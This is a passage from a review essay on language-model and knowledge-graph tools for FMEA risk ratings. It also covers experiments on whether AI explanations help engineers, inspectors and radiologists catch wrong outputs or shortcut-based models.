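The full system was much better, although its retrieved material still supported fewer than half of the statements it should have. The severity question also shows a problem with checking answers against citations. The text search over the graph retrieved three entries with severities of 6, 3 and 1, and GPT-4 answered that one failure was above 5. An engineer would have found that this answer matched its sources, but it was wrong because the search had retrieved only three entries. The full system answered correctly, but it retrieved only the number 14, not the failures it had counted.

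Query results come from facts in the FMEA, so Bahr and colleagues consider them highly reliable. The facts are reliable, but GPT-4 writes the query and could get it wrong. If it searched for severities of 5 or more instead of above 5, the database would return a wrong count without an error message. The text search would not start, because the query had returned something. An engineer needs to see the query and the matching rows to check a count.

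Ten people, some of them FMEA experts, also tried three look-up tasks with the chatbot and with the original Excel sheet. They rated the chatbot's usability at 4.71 out of 5 and Excel's at 2.10. They also judged correctness themselves, giving the chatbot 4.71 and Excel 4.38. The average task took 1 minute 19 seconds with the chatbot and 1 minute 51 seconds with Excel, but the times varied so much that ten people are too few to establish a difference. Some ratings seem to be missing. Ten people doing three tasks would give 30 scores, but the published averages cannot all come from 30 scores and are consistent with 21.

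The FMEA experts said that seeing the retrieved context helped them trust the answers, but some wanted a more thorough check of the data before anyone used the system on the shop floor. All three tasks involved finding information, and none tested whether participants would notice a wrong record or a citation that did not support the answer. The study therefore leaves open whether seeing the sources helps people catch mistakes.

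### Adding knowledge of the machine

Later systems put more engineering knowledge into the graph. In *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems*, Fujiu, Okazaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether attaching each maintenance record to a model of the machine's functions, behaviours and structures helps. They used Bahr and colleagues' retrieval method to search 168 maintenance records for a teaching line that assembles LEGO cars. Two experts with decades of experience had listed the possible causes of two failures.

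The machine model made little difference for a roof misaligned during assembly, a failure that many records described in nearly the same words as the query. It helped more for a roof that slipped in the robot's grip, which few records described, and in different words. For that failure, the top eight results covered five of the experts' eight causes with the model and three without it. All eight results with the model were correct, but three repeated causes already found. An engineer reading that list would see nothing wrong with any entry, yet three causes would be missing. These results come from only two failures on one small line.

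*Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (Okazaki, Kaminishi and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to produce the ranking itself. A language model breaks each entry in FMEA tables from several lines that assemble automotive pressure sensors into actions, states, components and parameters. A neural network then learns to predict links in the resulting graph, taking into account the order of the process steps. For a new failure, the network ranks possible causes from past tables, including causes that no table has linked to that failure.

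The system scored 0.719 on nDCG@20, a measure that gives more credit for relevant causes near the top of the first 20 and equals 1 for an ideal order. A graph network without these additions scored 0.559, and a retrieval system scored 0.450. The system can help find causes missing from a plant's own table, but its newly predicted links between failures and causes weaken the trace because they have no source record. An engineer can read past entries about the failure and about the cause, but she has to judge the link between them from her own knowledge of the line.

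### Recording the evidence and checking the analysis

Bahr and colleagues' graph has nodes for process steps, failure modes, effects, causes and measures, but none for the evidence behind a rating. An engineer can trace row B to an occurrence rating of 6, but not to the evidence for that rating. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that would record such evidence. Every statement a language model generates would come with its source documents and their versions, the reason for proposing it, its assumptions, any signs of uncertainty, and the reviewer's decision with a justification.

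For row B, the record would include the 40 log entries, the assumption that operators log every blockage, and a warning if the entries conflict. Reviewers would classify the support as direct, partial, absent or contradictory, and this check would have caught the 30 cleaning entries. If the plant later replaced the nozzle, the program would find all ratings that depended on the old one and send them back for review. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a generated risk score without recorded assumptions can mislead reviewers, and they treat all generated scores as candidates for an expert to accept or reject.

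They have not yet built or tested the framework. They plan to compare it with plain prompting and ordinary retrieval on at least two devices, using nine proposed measures that include the share of unsupported claims and the time experts spend on review. None of the nine covers whether a reviewer notices a false citation. Such grounding still appears to be rare. In their survey of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, prompting was the main method in 38, retrieval in 15 and a knowledge graph in 8.

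*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that performs systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and checks its own output. STPA looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. A controller can cause a hazard by failing to give a command, giving it when it should not, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too early or too late. An ordinary program creates a slot for each of these four possibilities for every command, and a language model must fill each slot by describing a hazard or explaining why none applies. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, overconfident claims and standards that are not on a reference list. The system will not produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer has written a reason for overriding them.

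The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. Adding 21 rules specific to safety analysis to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. With general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the average was only 1.05. This is good evidence that specific rules improve the responses, at least by the researchers' own scoring.

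The demonstration is weaker evidence about the hazards. A requirement that the check reject any bearing with less than 2 grams of grease passes the test for vague wording even if 2 grams is the wrong amount. The slots guarantee that the model covers every command on its list, but the model also writes that list, so any controller it omits gets no slots. Five models analysed the same three machines, and their average counts of unsafe commands ranged from 45 to 183 per machine. Tetteh and colleagues state that no practising safety engineers have scored the analyses, and they call such scoring the most important validation still missing.

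### Whether ontologies make a model verifiable

Younus and colleagues write that ontologies enable models that a machine can process and a human can verify. In support, they cite *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation*, in which Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou tested whether ChatGPT-4 could find errors in an ontology as well as people could. The test used 30 statements from a well-known teaching ontology about pizza, half of them faulty. In the researchers' earlier experiment, the majority vote of human participants was right on all 30. ChatGPT-4 was right 92% of the time, and on 29 of the 30 when the researchers combined its answers to three different wordings.

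The experiment suggests that people can check individual statements in an ontology when several people vote on each statement, each comes with an example from a menu, and the subject is as familiar as pizza. It did not involve failures, ratings or rankings. Checking that a blocked nozzle starves a bearing of lubricant is a similar task, and a greasing technician could probably do it. Checking an occurrence rating of 6 requires a count of failures, which an ontology does not supply. The claim is therefore reasonable for the links in the trace that people entered, but Younus and colleagues offer no evidence that it holds for the learned links. They acknowledge elsewhere in the review that hybrid systems can still drift from engineering logic and need proper validation.

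Even the verifiable links can be wrong. Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues note in *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models* that ontologies often contain modelling errors, especially when the builders are novices or subject experts with little ontology training. Automatic reasoning can detect a false statement only if it contradicts something else in the ontology. For example, if the plant removed row B's automatic check last year and nobody updated the graph, the detection rating of 4 would be wrong but still consistent with everything stored there. Shared nodes can also spread a mistake. In the BMW graph, detection ratings belong to measures, and the measure "Wait for work instruction" is linked to 17 causes, so one wrong rating could affect all 17.

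The BMW study's formal description has ratings from 1 to 5, but its sample rows include ratings as high as 9. A severity of 5 is the worst possible on the first scale and moderate on the second, so a graph that combines several plants' tables needs to store the scale with each rating.

A failure that nobody entered is harder to find. A graph can list the parts that have no failure modes, which is an advantage over a spreadsheet, but it can only list parts that somebody has entered. It wouldn't have helped the two hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses unless somebody had entered "give each dose" as a function that could fail. A systematic list like the one Tetteh and colleagues use could help here, since "not provided" is one of its four categories.

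Younus and colleagues report that building a good ontology requires both engineering knowledge and modelling skill, that much of the work is still manual, and that companies keep building their own versions because there are no common patterns. Fujiu and colleagues needed 165 nodes and 220 links to describe a six-step LEGO line before they stored any failures, and their 168 records then added 1,176 nodes. Okazaki and colleagues reduce this work by having a language model extract the concepts, but an engineer who wants to rely on the graph then has to check the extraction, which offsets some of the saved effort.

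### Readable models instead of explained ones

Most of these designs keep a learned model and surround it with readable knowledge. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should make the model itself readable. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, noting that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table.

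Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether somebody will be arrested again. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 inputs and whose formula is secret. More generally, Rudin argued that if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

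Explicit rules suit many FMEA inputs. Engineers who know how many blockages occurred and how many motors the plant built can divide the first number by the second and look up the occurrence rating. A neural network trained on those two numbers could only approximate the calculation, like the model that learned to multiply three ratings.

The usual objection is that readable systems lose accuracy on some tasks, particularly those that start from images, vibration signals or free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. The bearing tests partly support this. At the original speed, the convolutional network found more of the real faults than the readable hit-rate rule did, but at a new speed the rule found more, because the physics behind it still applied. A company that had tested only at the original speed would not have seen the rule's advantage.

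In the vehicle-hazard benchmark, the best language model also beat the simple rules on the final safety level, but a more careful set of rules might have matched it. Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build, and a company may not have either. But the language model still scored poorly, so its accuracy is a weak reason to give up a model that an engineer can read.

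For row B, a company can combine the two approaches. Repair notes are free text, and a language model will probably recognise more descriptions of a blocked nozzle than a list of keywords would. The model could mark each entry as a blockage or not, and an ordinary program could do the counting, division and lookup. An engineer could then check the learned step by comparing the 40 blockage labels with the notes and sampling the rejected entries to estimate how many blockages the model missed.

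## Experiments on whether explanations improve technical decisions

An engineer can approve a wrong rating even with a faithful explanation of it or links to the records behind it. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by running experiments in which people do a task with help from an AI system.

Measuring the effect of an explanation requires comparing people who see the system's output with an explanation to people who see the same output alone. A comparison with people who had no help would credit the explanation with whatever the AI's answer contributed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 100 people to solve difficult visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding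 a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. Without the answer-only group, explanations could have appeared to more than double people's accuracy.

### Accepting errors and overruling correct outputs

Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, such as an occurrence rating of 3 for a failure that deserves a 6. The opposite mistake, underreliance, means overruling an output that is correct. Together they determine how accurate people are with the AI's help:

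accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, a is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and c is the share of wrong outputs that they replace with the right answer.

Suppose a model's severity ratings are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that an explanation raises the share of correct ratings that engineers accept from 90% to 98%, but lowers the share of wrong ratings that they correct from 60% to 20%. The engineers' accuracy rises from 88.5% to 94.1%, although they correct only a third as many of the model's errors. The plant may be worse off if one of the uncorrected errors is a low severity rating for a dangerous failure. Experiments therefore have to report the two rates separately.

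Some experiments also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Without this step, researchers can't tell whether a person who accepted a wrong output was misled by it or would have made the same mistake anyway (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*).

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers approved or rejected 200 printed circuit boards from pictures. Of these, 28 had a defect, such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI-generated quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. A randomly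 chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had flagged as possibly defective. The final sample was 48 workers, who made 9,600 inspections and had nearly 14 years of experience on average.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. The main measure in both experiments was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of healthy items that people passed and the share of faulty items that they caught, so someone who passes everything scores 50%.

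| | Boards, score only | Boards, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

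The factory experiment provides only thin evidence about overreliance, although heatmaps appeared to reduce both kinds of mistake. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about only five boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards, and that 26 workers had heatmaps and 22 did not. On those five boards, workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 wrong outputs, and workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but five other errors might have given a different result.

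Nearly all of the gain came from reducing underreliance. Workers with only the scores made about 13 mistakes each on average, more than 12 of them by overruling a correct score. With heatmaps, the average fell to about 3 mistakes. The AI alone made 5, so workers without heatmaps would have done better on average by following it. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the AI.

Senoner and colleagues did not tell the workers how accurate the AI was. Simply telling them that it was right about 97% of the time might have led them to overrule fewer correct scores, even without a heatmap. The experiment had no group that could test this.

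The AI and the average worker in the heatmap group each missed about two of the 28 defects, but mostly different ones. The workers caught nearly all the defects that the AI missed, but each approved, on average, almost two boards that the AI had correctly flagged. If the factory had rechecked every board that either the worker or the AI rejected, it could have caught nearly all 28 defects while rechecking only about four good boards.

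The heatmaps probably helped because workers could quickly check a highlighted spot against the picture of the faultless board. Workers in both groups typically took about five seconds per board. Checking the spot doesn't seem to require much experience. When the researchers repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

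The radiologists also gained from heatmaps by accepting more of the AI's correct outputs. Both groups found the same share of lesions, but those with heatmaps wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with about 14 for the others. The heatmap group also overruled fewer of the AI's errors, but there were again only five wrong outputs, so this difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the heatmaps made radiologists more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, and their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right.

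Another radiology study, by contrast, found less automation bias, or uncritical following of the AI, when readers had heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press report, researchers manipulated some cases to see whether readers would follow the AI into an error. Among the least experienced readers, the rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. Among the most experienced, the rate was 30.0% without heatmaps, and even with them these readers made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases. The readers seem to have worked without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

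A highlight can also draw attention away from the rest of a picture. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), researchers tracked people's eye movements as they searched pictures of chocolate moulds for faulty bars, with AI highlights that were sometimes wrong. The researchers conclude in the journal version (2024) that highlights can discourage people from analysing the picture themselves, although individuals differed a lot.

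### The average effect is small

The gain at Siemens was unusually large. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people had to classify something, such as whether a review was fake. To compare different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with explanation − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores

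Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the AI's output improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is an improvement of less than one point. People who had both the AI's output and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations.

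Even the estimated effect of 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the experiments with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important inputs, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the output.

On the same scale, the published figures give an effect of about 1.0 for the heatmaps at Siemens and about 0.5 for those in the radiology experiment. Haag's data show little sign that the near-zero average hides many tasks where explanations help a lot and many where they do harm. Removing five unusual results left the average at 0.10 and eliminated most of the variation between studies that chance could not explain.

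The size of the effect determines how many people an experiment needs. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level,

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect size of 1.0 requires about 16 people per group, and detecting one of 0.09 requires about 2,000. If a company tries explanations on two groups of ten engineers and sees no improvement, it can therefore conclude only that the effect is probably not very large.

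Studies in industry are often small. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025) compared people with and without saliency maps, using ten subjects who each made 20 decisions. *Evaluating explainability of time series models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues) studied 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites. It measured which explanations the operators preferred, how satisfied they were, and whether they could predict the model's output (forward simulatability). These measures don't show whether the explanations improved decisions, because an operator who can predict that a model will raise an alarm may still not know whether the alarm is right.

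Larger experiments mostly use people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices. The explanations and other measures tested in these studies helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. But in the Siemens experiment, novices gained nearly as much from the heatmaps as factory workers did, so expertise alone is unlikely to explain why the heatmaps helped so much.

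Explanations can also feel helpful without improving decisions. Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people and found no benefit from explanations based on important inputs, on similar examples or on both. Examples made the AI's predictions seem easier to interpret, but people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice. An FMEA tool that justifies a rating by showing three similar failures from old tables could have the same effect.

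In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. So if an explanation makes an engineer more confident about a rating, that is not evidence that she has judged the rating more accurately.

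Earlier research that Cohen and colleagues summarise also found that a person working with an AI often does no better than the stronger of the two would alone.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit, and a person must accept or reject that answer. Without an explanation, she must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

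A list of important inputs rarely helps a reader judge whether the model's answer is correct, because it only describes how the model reached that answer. A model can reach a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible, and the explanation then reassures the reader when it shouldn't. If the model reaches a right answer for bad reasons, the reader may reject it, or suspect the model and have to solve the problem from scratch.

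Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people with AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 they did not. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The explanations clearly helped in the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, and in all five they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

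A later experiment complicates Fok and Weld's classification. One of the 24 results without a clear benefit came from logic questions with written explanations, which they judged not to allow verification. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and reused the expert explanations from the earlier experiment. They chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

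| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations reduced both overreliance and underreliance, plausibly because a logical argument contains everything needed to check it, so a reader can spot a step that doesn't follow. If so, whether an explanation allows verification depends on how clearly it is written as well as on the task. But each group had only 20 people, and no group answered without AI, so the experiment can't show that the best group did better than people alone. Even that group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

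Written explanations did worse on the visual puzzles, where people who read them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the two groups saw answers from different models. Still, one would expect such a difference if describing a visual pattern in words makes it no easier to check.

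Another option is to show people the AI's evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people checking factual claims, using cases in which the AI was not very confident. When the AI's judgement was right, seeing only the evidence it had found raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its judgement was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference. Other displays raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. For row B, the engineer would read the log entries about blocked nozzles and choose an occurrence rating before seeing the model's 6.

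People also have to make the effort to check an answer. Casolin and colleagues describe five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh that effort against the consequences of accepting a mistake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when good performance paid more.

On this view, a single decision doesn't require a faithful explanation. The severity model relied on the press station's name, so an explanation that attributes its rating to the danger of a loose clip striking a worker is false. The engineer can still check that the danger is real, and she correctly approves the 9. The false explanation does harm if she later concludes that the model understands danger to workers and lets it rate the same job at another station. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model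 or judging whether it will work elsewhere.

### From visible defects to future failures

None of these experiments involved engineers ranking failures, so their relevance to FMEA depends on how similar the tasks are. Some parts of an FMEA resemble the circuit-board task. If a model gives row A a severity of 9 and highlights the words about a clip flying out at a worker, an engineer can compare those words with the published criteria in a few seconds. If it bases a detection rating of 4 on the automatic check, she can look up the test results. Explanations that point to evidence like this could plausibly help as much as the heatmaps did.

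An occurrence rating is harder to check because it is a forecast. A missing component is visible in the picture, but a repair log can't show how many clips will come loose next year. Suppose again that the line has built 20,000 motors without a loose clip. The chance of that record is about 82% if the correct rating is 3 and about 14% if it is 4, so the record favours a 3 without ruling out a 4. No explanation could let an engineer verify the forecast, although one that cites the 20,000 motors would let her verify that count.

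Fok and Weld point out that whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on chance or on facts that neither the person nor the AI has, which limits what any explanation can do. This problem affects occurrence ratings for a new design, which has no log, more than ratings based on a long log from the same machine.

A ranking is also harder to check because the reader has to compare items. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a different maze, which has three exits. The AI picks one as the nearest and draws the route to it. The reader can confirm that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest. They predict that this explanation would not help, whereas drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. Similarly, an explanation of row B alone may convince an engineer that the greasing fault deserves its ratings, but to check that it belongs above the clip, she needs the ratings and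 evidence for both rows and the rule that combines the ratings.

Rejecting a wrong rating also helps less than rejecting a wrong inspection result. A board is either good or defective, so a worker who overrules a wrong result is always right, but an engineer who rejects an occurrence rating of 6 must choose among nine others. If the correct rating is 5 and she changes the 6 to a 4, her rating is as far off as the model's.

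The checks also take much longer. If reading the log entries behind one occurrence rating takes ten minutes, a 300-row table needs 50 hours, and an engineer with a deadline will probably accept many ratings unchecked. She could save time by checking only the ratings where the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its most likely option was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's. The people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were 60.5% accurate. The researchers made this calculation after the experiment, and the method depends on the top two options being close when the model is wrong. It would miss a wrong rating for a dangerous failure if the model gave that rating a high probability, so a plant should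 also check every row where an error in the rating could hide a risk of injury.

A trial on FMEA itself would need a way around the lack of correct answers. Senoner and colleagues knew which boards were defective, but two competent FMEA teams can disagree about half the entries in a table. Researchers could plant errors with known corrections, such as the 30 routine cleanings that a model counted as blocked nozzles in the earlier example. They could then randomly assign engineers to see the ratings alone, the ratings with SHAP values, or the ratings with the log entries, and record how often each group corrected the planted errors and how often it changed correct ratings.

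Later failures are a poor way to score individual decisions. An engineer who accepts a rating of 3 for a failure with a true probability of 0.001% has not made a mistake, even if the failure happens in the first week. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better with the information available at the time. For occurrence ratings, researchers could estimate which does better by giving engineers and the model the records from the first few years of several production lines, then comparing both sets of ratings with the failure counts from the following years.

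## Experiments on whether people notice a wrong basis

An engineer who approves a model for next year's failures needs to know whether today's ratings are right and whether the reason they are right will still hold. Checking ratings one at a time won't reveal that the severity model relied on the press station's name, because its rating of row A is correct. Testing may not reveal this either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, so accuracy stays high until conditions change.

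Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an extreme model that uses only race and gender to predict whether a law graduate will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, because most candidates in the data passed. A model that predicted everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

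Many engineers expect explanations to expose models that rely on a wrong basis. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, reports that explanations already support the debugging and validation of models in production. The circuit-board experiment by Senoner and colleagues couldn't test this use, because it scored workers only on whether they judged each board correctly.

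### A maintenance aid with the wrong inputs

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) used a task similar to failure rating. A decision aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The 24 participants were chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto. Ten had worked in process operations, for about two years on average, and eleven reported moderate familiarity with machine learning.

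The students had to follow the rules of an imaginary company. For each component, the aid was supposed to use five designated measurements. Some measurements, such as cooling efficiency, were calculated from several sensors and could be noisy. If one of these was within 0.5% of a threshold, the aid was supposed to give it the least weight. In 8 of the 48 trials, the aid's estimate was wrong, four times because it used the wrong measurements and four times because it used the wrong weights.

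Each student completed 12 trials, including two with wrong estimates, under each of four displays: no explanation, the weights as a bar chart, if-then rules, and both the chart and the rules. The display did not significantly affect how often students rejected the wrong estimates (p = 0.83), nor did it significantly affect their trust, confidence, workload or response times. Students identified the component's state correctly somewhat more often with the weights than without an explanation (p = 0.06), which was the closest result to a benefit.

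With two wrong estimates per student, each display had only 48 chances to show an effect. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with the weights as without an explanation, 1.30 times with the rules and 1.43 times with both. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the weights of

exp(0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.44) ≈ 0.6 to 3.4

If the students rejected half of the wrong estimates without an explanation, the interval is compatible with them rejecting anywhere from 37% to 77% with one. The best estimate would be 59%, and an experiment would need about 500 independent judgements per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The study is therefore weak evidence that such explanations don't help.

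The explanations could also add little in this task because the researchers had taught the students to work out each component's state from the sensor readings and thresholds, which every display included. A student could reject a wrong estimate by doing this calculation, without noticing the wrong input. No trial tested whether students would object to a correct estimate with a bad basis, which is the harder problem with the press-station model.

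Rajabiyazdi and colleagues simulated the explanations. They reduced the original model, which used 68 features and thousands of decision trees, to five features per component and calculated the weights themselves. They accept that students might have benefited more without this simplification. The rules also listed only features with a weight of at least 0.2, so a wrong feature with a weight of 0.15 would not have appeared.

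### Judging danger from example images

Concept-based explanations are meant to show what a network recognised in an input as well as which parts of the input affected its output. One kind displays other images that activate the network in a similar way. If a network classifies a scene as dangerous and all the example images show people close to railway tracks, closeness probably affected the classification, but if the distances vary, distance probably had no effect.

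In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) used this kind of explanation to test whether people object when a classifier relies on the background. The 59 participants, from a university participant pool, saw pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and five example images. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

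| Feature | Rating when all five images matched the picture | Rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features affected how dangerous a scene was, but the background did not, because all the pictures came from one railway testing facility and differed only in surface details. A classifier that relies on the background may fail elsewhere, so participants who understood this should have given higher ratings when the background varied.

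Only five of the 59 participants (8.5%) preferred a varied background by at least 5 points. Fourteen (23.7%) preferred a constant background by that margin, and the other 40 (67.8%) showed a difference of less than 5 points. The instruction video had warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will work on other images.

When the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. In those trials the AI had apparently not used the distance, the most important fact about the danger, and people gave it credit for recognising the scenery. Of the combinations tested, this one is most like the press-station model, which relies on the place and not on the flying clip.

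The ratings don't show whether people overlooked the constant background or saw it and didn't mind. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether the features in the images matter for danger. Müller had found a similar substitution in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025). Participants were told that the AI could only detect people, not assess risk, yet the strongest influence on their ratings was where people stood relative to the tracks. An engineer could make the same mistake by approving a severity model because injury appears in its explanation, without checking what else the model used.

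People notice an irrelevant basis when nothing relevant accompanies it. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate a similar simulated AI with five kinds of example images. The average rating was 62.8 when the images closely matched the scene and 31.9 when they shared only a surface detail with it, such as red clothing. It was 39.9 when the position of the people in the images relative to the tracks varied.

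Participants were less discerning about actions. When the picture showed someone walking on the tracks, they gave about the same rating whether the example images showed various actions on the tracks (54.8) or only people standing there (56.6). Images of various actions suggest that the AI had recognized the general situation of being on the tracks, while images of only standing people suggest that it had mistaken walking for standing. Some participants complained that the images were not precise enough, but nobody said they were too precise.

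The AI's scores also depended heavily on whether people agreed with its verdict. When they agreed, it scored 44.3 or 50.5, depending on the verdict, even if its example images had only clothing in common. When they disagreed, it scored 40.7 or 33.1, even if the images matched closely. Müller did not test this comparison, and the instructions let participants take the correctness of the verdict into account. Still, it suggests that people will judge a model leniently if it is usually right, but for a bad reason.

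### Cues that people did find

Other experiments had better results. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. For each explanation method, 25 crowd workers judged whether the border had influenced a prediction.

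| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients heatmap | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People shown Integrated Gradients explanations did little better than guessing, but they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Even with the best method, people raised many false alarms. If one model in ten used the border, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

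Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that ordinary heatmaps can also help. Their classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied examples of its decisions, then predicted its answers for new pictures shown without explanations. In the last session, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanations.

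Heatmaps brought no clear benefit in another of their tasks, where a classifier had mislabelled half of the pictures. The husky experiment also tested whether people learned the classifier's rule, not whether they objected to it. Someone can correctly predict that the classifier will answer "wolf" whenever there is snow without concluding that it is unfit for use.

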